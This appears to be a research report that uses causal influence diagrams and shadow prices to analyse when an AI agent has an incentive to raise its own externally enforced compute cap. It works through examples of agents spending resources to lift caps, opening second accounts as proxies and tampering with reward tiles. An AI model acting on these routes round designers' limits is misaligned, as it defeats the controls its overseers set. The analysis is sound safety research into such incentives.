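# Does an AI agent have a reason to change its own resource cap? An analysis with causal influence diagrams

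## Capped agents and causal influence diagrams

A resource cap is a limit, enforced from outside an AI agent, on the computing power, time or money the agent may use. For example, an operating system might end a process after an hour, or a billing service might refuse further calls once an account is empty. A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes represent an agent's decisions and others represent its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. Researchers use these diagrams to identify the parts of an agent's surroundings, including the cap, that the agent could gain by influencing.

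Suppose an agent gets a value of C/10 from spending C units of compute on a task, up to 10 units. A cap stops it at 6 units, so it gets 0.6. If it can spend 1 unit to raise the cap to 10, it has 9 units left for the task and gets 0.9. Does the agent have a reason to change the cap?

The arithmetic suggests that an agent does have a reason to change its cap, but answering the question beyond a single example requires a definition of "reason". Here, an agent has a reason to change its cap if its decision's effect on the cap makes a difference to its expected utility. An agent might raise its cap as a by-product of some other action and have no use for the extra units, or it might have a use for them but no way to change the cap. Neither agent has a reason in this sense. The definition implies nothing about what the agent feels, if it feels anything.

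Subtracting a penalty for each unit from the agent's score changes what the agent optimises, and a high enough penalty makes stopping early its best choice. A cap leaves the score unchanged and relies on something else to stop the agent, so a seventh unit would still be worth 0.1 to the agent even though the cap prevents it from getting one.

### Instrumental goals

The formula C/10 does not include the cap, so an agent that maximises it would act on the cap only as a means to that end. A goal of this kind is usually called an instrumental goal, as opposed to a final goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake.

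In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk, Omohundro (2009) made the well-known argument that AI systems will try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter because more of these helps with almost any goal. His example was a robot built to play chess. He also considered designers who use operating-system barriers to stop a system from rewriting its own code, and predicted that a capable system would treat the barriers as problems to solve. He was discussing self-modification, but a compute cap is also a barrier, and the argument extends to it fairly easily.

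Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He counts acquiring computational resources among these aims, since they let an agent run faster and for longer. Even an agent with a modest goal may have a use for more resources. One that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to check that it has made 32, as long as checking doesn't sacrifice anything it values. Bostrom added that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may often find the investment not worthwhile, and that competition with other agents further complicates the prediction. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for these aims because it suggests an inner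 urge, and noted that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns even though doing so serves many of their ends.

Researchers dispute how far the general thesis holds. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found the arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory to examine whether the thesis is true. As late as 2024, Carey wrote in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that nobody had formally defined a convergent instrumental goal.

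The question about the cap concerns one agent with one objective and one limit, so it needs no claim about what most agents would do. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition that fits a single case. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn increases the reward that the agent observes. Both conditions are causal, so checking them requires a causal model.

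### Causal models and interventions

The standard formalism is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Its exogenous variables represent everything the model leaves unexplained and contain all its randomness. Each endogenous variable has a function that determines its value from its direct causes and its own exogenous variable. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph, which must have no cycles. An arrow means that one variable may depend directly on another, while a missing arrow rules this out.

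Carey uses a sprinkler and a lawn to show what such a model can do. The sprinkler is on half the time. The grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass can infer that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9. If they lay healthy turf themselves, they learn nothing about the sprinkler, and the probability that it is on stays at 0.5. Laying the turf is an intervention, written do(H = 1), where H = 1 means the grass is healthy. The modeller replaces the function that normally sets H with a constant and leaves all the other functions unchanged. The effects of an intervention run only forward along the arrows. Turning the sprinkler on by hand, do(S = 1), therefore raises the probability of healthy grass to 0.9.

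Counterfactual questions, which start from what has happened, are harder. For example, given that this grass is healthy, would it have been healthy with the sprinkler on? Two models can match on every figure in the last paragraph and still give different answers. Suppose that on one lawn a tenth of the grass is healthy only when the sprinkler is off, and the rest only when it is on. On a second lawn, a tenth is always healthy, a tenth never is, and the rest is healthy only when the sprinkler is on. The answer is 90% for the first lawn and 100% for the second. Answering a counterfactual question therefore requires the functions themselves as well as a table of what happens under each intervention. The test for an incentive is counterfactual, so it needs a structural model.

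### Adding an agent

An influence diagram sorts the nodes of such a graph into three types. Decision nodes are what the agent chooses, utility nodes are what it maximises, and chance nodes are everything else. (Some later papers call chance nodes "structure nodes".) *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the types with a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The recommendation is the decision node and the user's fitness is the utility node. Physical activity and the step count from a fitness tracker are chance nodes. Activity affects both the step count and fitness, but the system cannot observe activity directly and has to rely on the step count.

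An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it chooses. In the calorie example, an information link runs from the step count to the recommendation, but none runs from physical activity. A policy is a rule that turns the available information into a choice, possibly with some randomness. Once a policy is fixed, every variable has a probability distribution, so the policy has an expected utility, written $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$ for policy $\pi$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utility nodes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility, so there may be several optimal policies.

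An influence diagram is causal if all its arrows, not just those leading out of the decision, stand for causal relationships. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) add functions and exogenous variables to such a diagram and call the result a structural causal influence model, after an earlier proposal by the statistician Philip Dawid. The decision node has no function until the agent's policy supplies one. The model is then an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and counterfactuals make sense. For the capped agent, the decision would be whether to spend a unit on the limit, the cap and the amount of work done would be chance nodes, and C/10 would be the utility.

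### The nested counterfactual

Most decisions affect utility by more than one route. A nested counterfactual separates the route through a particular variable from all the others, which we must do before we can say that influencing that variable is a means to the agent's goal.

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that picks posts to show a user and scores itself by clicks. The posts D affect the clicks U directly, because some posts are more clickable than others. They also affect the user's opinions O, which in turn affect what the user clicks on. The designers are happy for the system to earn clicks by finding good posts, but not by changing the user's opinions.

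Suppose the current policy shows political posts, and let d stand for the alternative of showing apolitical ones. The calculation starts by holding the exogenous variables fixed, so that it concerns the same user in the same circumstances throughout. It then runs the model under do(D = d) and notes the opinion that results, $O_d$. Everything else from that run can go. In a second run the posts are the political ones again, but an intervention sets the user's opinion to the value noted in the first. The clicks in this second run are the nested counterfactual $U_{O_d}$. Some invented numbers show how it differs from an ordinary intervention:

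| Quantity | Posts shown | Opinion held | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U$, the actual policy | political | as after political posts | 8 |
| $U_d$, an ordinary intervention | apolitical | as after apolitical posts | 4 |
| $U_{O_d}$, the nested counterfactual | political | as after apolitical posts | 5 |

Switching to apolitical posts would lose the system 4 clicks, a total that combines the effects of both routes. Changing only the opinion would lose 3, so under its current policy the system gains 3 clicks from its posts' effect on the user's opinion. If $U_{O_d}$ had been 8, the posts might still have changed the user's opinion, but as a side effect that gained the system no clicks.

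Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive way to picture this in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. They split the agent's decision into two copies, one that affects the world only through the chosen variable and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, the variable is a tool for the agent. When the cap replaces the user's opinion as the variable, the first copy sets the cap and does nothing else. The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive also requires the difference to appear under every optimal policy.

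Carey acknowledges a weakness in the construction. It combines two incompatible worlds, one in which the user sees political posts and one in which the same user sees apolitical ones, and no experiment can observe both. Some statisticians object to such quantities because estimating them from data takes assumptions that no experiment could test. The objection is weaker when people built the system and know how its parts connect. *Agent Incentives* similarly says that causal relationships often follow directly from design choices. A cap is usually a piece of software with a known limit and a known rule for stopping the agent, so a designer can often read the relevant functions off the code. But the designer may have to estimate how the task's value depends on compute.

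### From decision analysis to AI incentives

Influence diagrams began as an aid for human decision-makers. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates the invention of the diagrams to the mid-1970s, while *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard, Matheson and colleagues, 2006) dates their first use to 1973. In that first use, analysts studying political conflict in the Persian Gulf wanted to measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. A decision tree needs a separate branch for every sequence of events, and there were far too many sequences for that. A diagram with one node per variable was small enough to work with, and it also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to one another.

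Decision analysts also developed two measures that AI researchers later adopted. The value of information is how much better a decision-maker could do by learning a variable's value before choosing. The value of control is how much better it could do by setting the variable.

The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues applied these tools to artificial agents. It assumed that the agent would choose well, rather than trying to help someone do so, and asked what the agent would have an incentive to observe or control. Its test for control, the "intervention incentive", identifies variables that would be valuable to control, including some that the agent cannot affect. In an example from Everitt, Fox and colleagues, Mr Jones is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would benefit from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler cannot change it. Two years later, *Agent Incentives* added the instrumental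 control incentive, which uses a nested counterfactual to pick out only variables that the decision can influence.

Both notions are useful for analyzing a capped agent. If a perfect barrier prevents the agent from changing its cap, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the cap. The value of control is still positive, because the extra 4 units would be worth just as much to the agent as before. The designer is therefore relying entirely on the barrier to keep the cap in place.

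### Reward tampering, and why a cap resembles a reward function

The application closest to the cap is in the reward tampering paper, first released in 2019 and revised in 2021. It deals with reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts to maximise a reward signal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call everything that produces this signal the reward process: the program that computes the reward, the data that feed it and, in some systems, a channel through which a user can correct it. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence by the agent on this process, which weakens or breaks the link between the reward the agent observes and the task its designers intended.

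The definition excludes cases in which an agent only exploits a badly written reward. Carey mentions an agent in the racing game *Coast Runners* that learned to collect power-ups repeatedly instead of finishing the course. The scoring program ran as written, so this was gaming rather than tampering. Omohundro described a clear case of tampering in his talk, in which a chess robot whose goal is to maximize the number in its register of games won stops playing chess and increments the register instead.

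The reward tampering paper illustrates tampering with a small grid world. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds, and the designers want diamonds in a goal area. One tile sets the reward for rocks and another sets the reward for diamonds. Each reward is either +1 or −1, and stepping on a tile flips its value. The values start out reversed, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and the user corrects them if the agent passes by. The designers are counting on the agent to pass the user and stay off the tiles. An agent that maximises observed reward gets more by setting both tiles to +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds.

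The stored limit of a capped agent is much like those tiles. It is a part of the world that the agent may be able to change, and may benefit from changing, but the design works as intended only while the agent leaves it alone. The meter that records how much the agent has used corresponds to the data that feed a reward function.

Raising a cap differs from tampering with a reward function. After the grid-world agent flips a tile, its reward no longer measures what the designers care about. But the score C/10 still measures the task accurately after the capped agent raises its limit from 6 to 10, and the agent does complete more of the task, so this is not reward tampering by the published definition. Omohundro suggested that the chess robot's problem disappears if its utility refers to what people want to happen in the world and not to a number in a register. That remedy doesn't help here,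 because the capped agent's utility already refers to work done in the world, which is why more compute is useful to it. The results on reward functions therefore do not automatically apply to caps. Someone has to redraw the diagram with the cap in it and check whether each of the reward tampering paper's assumptions and remedies still holds.

No published paper appears to have used causal influence diagrams to analyze whether an agent has an incentive to change its own resource cap. The definitions of causal influence diagrams, nested counterfactuals and instrumental control incentives come from published work, as do the theorems about them and the analysis of reward tampering. This report uses those definitions to derive the example of the 6-unit cap, the comparison between a cap and a reward function, and every conclusion about when a capped agent has an incentive to change its cap, so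 any mistakes in these are the report's own.

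## Testing a simple diagram for the incentive

The smallest useful diagram of a capped agent has four nodes. The decision D is whether to leave the cap alone or spend a unit on raising it. L is the level of the cap, C is the amount of work done on the task, and U is the agent's utility.

```
        L
      ↗   ↘
    D ───→ C ───→ U
```

The arrow from D to L means that the agent can change the cap, and the arrow from L to C means that the cap limits the work. The arrow from D to C means that any unit the agent uses to raise the cap is no longer available for the task. The agent gets utility only from the task, so the only arrow into U comes from C. For now, L stands for the whole cap mechanism, including the meter and the rule that stops the agent, and D is a single choice the agent makes before work begins.

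The running example supplies the functions:

$$L = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } D = \text{raise} \\ 6 & \text{if } D = \text{leave} \end{cases} \qquad C = \min(10,\ L - k) \qquad U = C/10$$

The variable k is the number of units the attempt uses, which is 1 if the agent tries to raise the cap and 0 if it doesn't. The attempt always works, so the model contains no randomness. The formula for C assumes that the agent uses every unit it has left, up to the task's maximum of 10. Each unit of work adds 0.1 to utility, so stopping earlier would reduce it.

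As before, leaving the cap alone earns 0.6 and raising it earns 0.9. The difference of 0.3 doesn't measure the effect of the higher cap alone, because the attempt to raise the cap also uses one unit. The formal definition separates the effect of the cap from the effect of using that unit.

### The definition

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define the instrumental control incentive for models with one decision. An agent has this incentive on a variable X, in a decision context $o$, if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

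$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid o\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid o\,].$$

The decision context is what the agent knows when it chooses. The right-hand side is the utility it expects from following its policy, and the left-hand side is the nested counterfactual for another action, d. The condition holds when, under every optimal policy, the agent would expect a different utility if X alone had the value that some other action would have given it. In the running example, no arrow enters D, so the agent has nothing to observe and the context can be omitted.

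The formula doesn't specify whether d means one alternative action or all of them. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier version of the definition, which requires the two sides to differ for at least one alternative. Requiring a difference for every d would make the definition impossible to satisfy, because one possible d is the action the agent takes anyway, which leaves X and the utility unchanged.

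The two sides can differ in either direction, so the definition also covers changes that hurt the agent. Suppose the agent can't raise its cap but can reuse saved results worth 3 units of work, and that doing so triggers a rule that lowers the cap from 6 to 5. Reusing the results is the best plan, since it gets 8 units done instead of 6. If the cap stayed at 6, the same plan would get 9 done. The two sides are 0.9 and 0.8, so the agent formally has an instrumental control incentive on the cap, even though its plan would go better if it didn't affect the cap. The designer has to check which side is larger to find out whether the agent gains from the change.

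Because the definition requires the test to hold for "every optimal policy", the incentive can also be formally absent when raising the cap is one of the agent's best plans. Suppose that the agent in the running example could instead rent a machine outside the cap and do 9 units of work there. Renting and raising the cap would then both earn 0.9. The level of the cap makes no difference to an agent that rents, so one optimal policy fails the test and the incentive is formally absent, even though the agent could still choose to raise the cap.

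### When the attempt always works

Without the rented machine, the running example has only one optimal policy, which is to always raise the cap. An agent that raises the cap with probability p expects 0.6 + 0.3p, which is highest when p = 1. So the test needs to consider only this policy, and the only alternative action is to leave the cap unchanged.

The calculation first finds what the cap would be if the agent left it alone, which is 6. It then supposes that the agent spends one unit to raise the cap, but the cap stays at 6. The agent has 5 units left for the task and earns 0.5 instead of 0.9. Because these values differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on its cap.

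| Utility | Cap at 6 | Cap at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves the cap alone | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Agent spends 1 unit on raising it | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Only the 0.6 and the 0.9 can happen in this model. The 0.5 and the 1.0 each combine one plan with the cap that the other plan would produce. With all four values, we can split the 0.3 gain from raising the cap into the 0.4 added by the higher cap and the 0.1 lost by spending a unit to get it. Researchers who study causal mediation (how one variable affects another through a third) call an effect like the 0.4 a natural indirect effect. Everitt and colleagues point out that an instrumental control incentive is an effect of this kind that is present under every optimal policy.

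The same table can show whether the agent intends to change its cap. Carey describes two tests of intent. One, equivalent to an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, checks whether the rejected plan would do at least as well as the chosen plan if it led to the same outcome. Leaving the cap alone would earn 1.0 if the cap were 10 anyway, more than the chosen plan's 0.9, so the agent intends the change by this test. Carey's own test checks whether the chosen plan would be at least as bad as the rejected one without that outcome. The chosen plan would then earn 0.5, less than the rejected plan's 0.6, so the agent passes this test too. This is a stricter requirement than the one for an instrumental control incentive, where any difference from 0.9 is enough. Tests of intent also use a model of what the agent believes, which may differ from how the cap really works.

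### The path rule

A designer may know which parts of a system affect which others long before knowing any of the functions, and the path rule is a test for that situation. A diagram permits an incentive if at least one model with the same arrows has that incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through X.

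The four-node diagram permits the incentive because the path D → L → C → U runs through the cap, L. One such path is enough, even though the path D → C → U avoids the cap. The rule also permits incentives on C and U, which is correct because the agent does the work to gain utility.

The "only if" half of the theorem, called soundness, guarantees that if no such path exists, no model with that diagram has the incentive. The proof is short. If no directed path runs from D through X to U, then either no path runs from D to X or no path runs from X to U, because otherwise the two paths would join to form one from D through X to U.

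1. Suppose no path runs from D to X. Changing the decision affects only variables downstream of it, so $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$ for every setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables. The nested counterfactual then holds X at the value it already had, and utility stays the same.
2. Suppose no path runs from X to U. Holding X at any value affects only variables downstream of X. No utility node is among them, so utility again stays the same.

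In both cases $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ for every $\varepsilon$. Averaging over $\varepsilon$ gives equal expectations, so the incentive is absent. The proof doesn't use the particular functions, so a designer can apply the rule without knowing them. It also doesn't assume an optimal policy, so even a badly trained agent can't gain or lose utility through a variable that lies on no path from its decision to its utility.

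The "if" half, called completeness, shows only that at least one model of the diagram has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove it by constructing such a model for any diagram with a suitable path. The decision is 0 or 1, every later node on the path copies the node before it, and everything off the path is 0. For the cap, this means L = D, C = L and U = C. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives U = 1. If L takes the value it would have had under the choice of 0, the same policy gives U = 0. The two values of U differ, so this model has the incentive.

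That model isn't a realistic description of a resource cap, but the proof needs only one example. The proof shows that no better rule based on arrows alone is possible, because any rule that excluded more diagrams would be wrong about a model like this one. It provides no evidence that a particular agent with a particular cap has the incentive.

The path rule excludes side effects by design. Suppose an agent's best plan involves restarting a server, and the restart resets a cap on another team's job. The agent changes that cap under every optimal policy, but no path leads from the cap to the agent's utility, so the rule excludes an instrumental control incentive. Carey defines a separate "impact incentive" for such cases. It is present when every optimal policy moves a variable more than a set distance from where some baseline policy would leave it. A diagram permits an impact incentive whenever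 the variable and a utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if they lie on separate paths. A designer who wants a limit to stay where it is, whatever the agent's reason for moving it, also has to check for an impact incentive.

### Value of control

Now remove the arrow from D to L, so that the cap stays at 6 whatever the agent does and the best plan earns 0.6. The path rule excludes an instrumental control incentive on the cap, because no path from D reaches it, but the cap still has value of control. By the definition that Everitt and colleagues give, the value of control of a variable X is positive when this difference is above zero:

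$$\max_{g}\,\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{g}] \;-\; \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}]$$

Here g is any new function that sets X from its direct causes and its own exogenous variable. The first term is the best the agent could do if it also chose how X is set, and the second is the best it can do with X set as it is now. The difference is the value of control. An agent that could set its own cap would choose 10 and earn 1.0, so when the agent can't set the cap, the cap's value of control is 0.4.

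| | Agent can raise the cap for 1 unit | Cap is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Best utility as things stand | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Best utility if the agent could set the cap | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Value of control | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Utility gained through the decision's effect on the cap | 0.4 | 0 |
| Instrumental control incentive | present | absent |

Value of control is lower for the agent that can change its cap. That agent already gets most of the benefit of a higher cap, so setting the cap directly would save it only the unit it spends trying to raise it. A low value of control is therefore not evidence that an agent will leave its cap alone.

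The graphical test for value of control is whether there is a directed path from X to a utility node. The decision doesn't have to come before X, so L → C → U counts whether or not the agent can affect the cap. Before applying the test, the modeller has to delete information links from observations that an optimal policy can ignore, since a variable that affects only useless observations isn't worth controlling. The path rule doesn't need this step because its paths start at the decision and, in a graph without cycles, can't return to it.

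The "intervention incentive" in the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues was the same concept as positive value of control. It applied even to variables the agent couldn't affect and to variables that were useful only for the information they provided. In the calorie example, better firmware for the fitness tracker would make the step count more accurate, so the system had an intervention incentive on the firmware. The paper acknowledged that an agent can do nothing about a variable its decisions don't affect, and compared having an incentive on such a variable to wishing that gravity were weaker.

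Carey and colleagues replaced the concept because it overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy. Under the 2019 definition, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it can't bring that about. Their main example is a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The lecturer would gain from controlling illness, which keeps some students away, but the decision doesn't affect who falls ill. It does affect attendance, which affects the test results. Their new concept, the "control incentive", therefore includes attendance and excludes illness. The 2021 paper renamed it the "instrumental control incentive" and went back to the older term "value of control" for the 2019 concept.

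The 2019 concept is still useful when the diagram might be wrong. Everitt and colleagues noted that a model is often only an approximation, and that an agent may find a way to influence something its designers thought was out of reach. They cited a demonstration that the right sequence of moves can make *Super Mario* run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own reward function. A designer who has left out the arrow from D to L because the cap seems secure can use the 0.4 to estimate what the agent would gain if the cap is not secure.

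### From a diagram to a model

A diagram can rule out an instrumental control incentive on the cap, but it can't show that one is present. For instance, raising the cap in the running example from 6 to 12 would leave every arrow in place but remove the incentive, since the task can use only 10 units. To find out whether the incentive is present, the designer has to specify the functions and do the calculation. Even if it is present, the agent may not raise its cap, because the drawbacks of trying may outweigh the benefits.

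A diagram that permits an incentive may not make one likely. Carey wrote in 2024 that researchers had yet to establish how often models have the incentives that their diagrams permit. In statistics, when a graph allows two variables to depend on each other, they are known to do so in almost all models with that graph, and Carey suggested that a proof about incentives might follow the same pattern. But such a theorem might not help much with caps, because engineers often set limits well above what a task needs, and over that range the work done doesn't depend on the limit. These flat functions are common in real systems, even though a mathematician might count them as rare exceptions.

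A diagram also doesn't measure the strength of an incentive. If the task were worth C/1000 instead of C/10, the diagram would be the same, but the utility gained through the cap would fall from 0.4 to 0.004. Everitt and colleagues list this as a limitation of their results, and in a later post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues leave quantifying an agent's degree of influence to future work.

A wrong diagram can lead us to rule out an incentive that exists. In the running example the cap depends only on the decision, so a modeller could define C directly from the decision, as 9 if the agent raises the cap and 6 if it leaves it alone. The diagram would then have no arrow from L to C, and the path rule would exclude the incentive. Records of the agent at work wouldn't show the mistake, because both versions predict the same results for every policy. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams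 to show why every arrow has to represent a real causal relationship. Intervening on the cap tells the two versions apart. If someone holds the limit at 6 after the agent has used its unit, the real system does 5 units of work, but the faulty model predicts 9.

Even an accurate diagram rules out incentives for only one variable at a time. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can serve as a proxy for it. Suppose the agent can't change its 6-unit cap but can spend 1 unit to open a second account with a cap of 4. The path rule correctly excludes an incentive on the original cap, but the agent opens the second account, does 9 units of work and earns 0.9, the same as if it had raised the cap to 10.

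## When a higher cap is worth pursuing

Whether an optimal agent tries to raise its cap depends on how much the extra resources are worth, how much the attempt uses up and how likely it is to work.

### The shadow price of a cap

Economists call the value of one more unit of a limited resource its shadow price. In the running example, if the cap is below 10, raising it by one unit lets the agent do one more unit of work, worth 0.1. Once the cap reaches 10, the task has no use for another unit, so the shadow price is zero. A cap is binding if it stops the agent from using resources that would raise its utility, as the 6-unit cap does.

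A standard way to calculate a shadow price is to replace the limit with a charge. With a cap of 6 units, the agent's score becomes

$$C/10 - \lambda\,(C - 6)$$

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the charge for each unit above 6 and the refund for each unit below it. If λ is less than 0.1, the agent does best by working all 10 units, which scores 1 − 4λ. If λ is more than 0.1, it does best by doing nothing and collecting a refund of 6λ. The correct λ makes the agent's best score as low as possible. That happens at 0.1, where the best score is 0.6, the same as the capped agent earns. The multiplier therefore equals the shadow price.

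*Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, gives the general result. If the charge reproduces the optimum of the original problem, and the optimal value changes smoothly with the limit, the multiplier is the rate at which that value changes as the limit changes. A limit that the best solution doesn't reach has a multiplier of zero. Even for larger changes, raising a cap by Δ units can add at most λΔ. Raising the cap from 6 to 10 adds 0.4, which equals this bound. Raising it from 6 to 12 also adds 0.4, less than the bound of 0.6, because the last two units are useless.

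At a cap of exactly 10 the rate changes abruptly, and every λ from 0 to 0.1 solves the problem. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) shows that in such cases any multiplier is an upper bound on the shadow price, and recommends the smallest. Here the smallest is 0, the value of an eleventh unit, and the largest is 0.1, the amount the agent would lose if the cap fell by one unit.

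Reinforcement learning uses the same method for constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts repeatedly to earn reward, each action has a cost, and the expected total cost must stay below a limit. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual training procedure, which alternates between improving the policy at the current multiplier λ and adjusting λ. The multiplier tends to rise while the agent exceeds the limit and to fall while it stays below. If even the policy with the highest expected cost stays within the limit, the constraint has no effect and the multiplier is zero, as *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) points out.

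In *CLAUSE*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained three cooperating agents this way. The agents collect facts from a large database so a language model can answer a question, and they have separate budgets for edits, steps and tokens (the units of text that a language model reads). Each budget has its own multiplier, and Zhao and colleagues interpret the one for tokens as the gain in accuracy from one more token. Designers can therefore use this kind of training to estimate how much the agents would gain from a looser budget. Tightening the step budget reduced accuracy little or not at all, which suggests that the shadow price of a step was close to zero over that range.

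These multipliers apply to limits on average use, whereas a cap usually applies to every run. Bingham (2026) separates the two cases in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, a study of how to choose medical tests on a budget. The multiplier is the slope of the best achievable value with respect to the budget when the budget limits expected cost, but not necessarily when it limits the cost of each patient's tests.

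The difference can be large. Suppose a task is worth 1 if the agent does all 10 units and nothing otherwise. If the cap limits the agent to an average of 6 units per run, it can do the whole task in 60% of runs and nothing in the rest, which earns 0.6 on average. Each extra unit of average use is then worth 0.1. If the cap is instead 6 units in every run, the agent earns nothing, and a seventh unit wouldn't help. The cap's shadow price is therefore zero, but raising the cap to 10 would be worth 1, which a designer who looks only at the value of the next unit would miss.

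### When an attempt pays

So far, attempts to raise the cap have always worked. Let q be the probability that an attempt works, and assume that it uses one unit either way. The agent then has 9 units left if it succeeds and 5 if it fails, so trying earns

$$0.9q + 0.5(1 - q) = 0.5 + 0.4q.$$

Leaving the cap alone earns 0.6, so trying pays only when q is above 0.25.

We can also get this threshold by counting units. Trying adds 4q units on average and uses one, so it is worthwhile when 4q is more than 1. The value of a unit cancels out because the attempt uses the same resource the agent could gain. The threshold would still be 0.25 if the task were worth C/1000 instead of C/10. Giving an agent less valuable work therefore doesn't change whether an attempt is worthwhile, unless the attempt also has some other kind of downside.

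The threshold depends on how tight the cap is. In the table below, a successful attempt always raises the cap to 10 and uses one unit.

| Cap | Utility if left alone | Trying pays when q is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | above 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.4 | above 0.167 |
| 6 | 0.6 | above 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.8 | above 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | never |

The shadow price is 0.1 in every row, so it can't explain the differences. Success brings more units when the cap is lower, which makes even unreliable attempts worthwhile. With a cap of 9, success only replaces the unit the agent spent.

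Whether an attempt is worthwhile also depends on how many units it uses. Even if it always works, raising the cap from 6 to 10 isn't worthwhile if it uses 4 units or more, since the agent would have at most 6 left. Designers can also make failure worse for the agent by having the system end the run after a failed attempt. Failure would then earn nothing instead of 0.5, and an attempt would be worthwhile only if q were above two thirds.

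### Incentive and intent

When q is 0.2, trying to raise the cap has expected utility 0.58 and leaving it alone has 0.6. The only optimal policy is to leave it alone, but the agent still has an instrumental control incentive on the cap. If the agent tried to raise the cap, it would be 10 with probability 0.2 and 6 otherwise. If the agent had that cap while following its actual plan, which doesn't spend a unit on trying, its expected utility would be 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. This differs from 0.6, so the incentive is present, as it is for every q above zero.

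*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) explains that an incentive of this kind concerns whether controlling a variable would help or hurt an optimal policy, while intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. At q = 0.2 the incentive is a useful warning, because if q rose to 0.3 the agent would start trying to raise its cap, although the diagram would look the same.

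*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes a test of intent that Carey calls additive intent, because it adds the result to the rejected plan. Carey's own test, subtractive intent, removes the result from the chosen plan.

| | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the cap alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Try to raise it | 0.58 | 0.70 |
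| Leave it alone, but get the cap that trying would produce | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Try, but the cap stays at 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best plan | leave | try |
| Instrumental control incentive on the cap | present | present |
| Intent to influence the cap, by either test | absent | present |

At q = 0.5 the agent tries to raise the cap, and it passes both tests of intent. Leaving the cap alone would be better than trying if it led to the same cap (0.80 against 0.70), and trying would be worse than leaving it alone if the cap stayed at 6 (0.50 against 0.60). At q = 0.2 the agent leaves the cap alone and fails both tests. Trying would earn less than leaving it alone if the cap stayed at 6 (0.50 against 0.60), and leaving it alone would earn more than trying even if both led to the same cap that trying would produce (0.68 against 0.58). The agent leaves the cap alone to save a unit for the task.

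The two tests can disagree when a plan has several benefits. For example, suppose an agent with a cap of 6 has a 10-unit job that it can move, without penalty, to a second machine with a cap of 9 and saved results worth 4 units of work. Moving lets it finish the whole job. If the agent could have the saved results without moving, it would also finish all 10 units, but with only a cap of 9 it would finish 9. The additive test therefore counts only the saved results as intended. The subtractive test counts both benefits as intended, because the agent would still finish at least 9 units if moving lost either one, and moving would be no better than staying only if it lost both.

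In this example, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the cap by itself, because with the saved results it would finish the task even with a cap of 6. Only the subtractive test identifies the cap, because it can treat several variables as a group. This is useful to a designer who plans to delete the saved results, because the agent would then do 9 units on the second machine instead of 6 on the first, and the higher cap would become its reason for moving.

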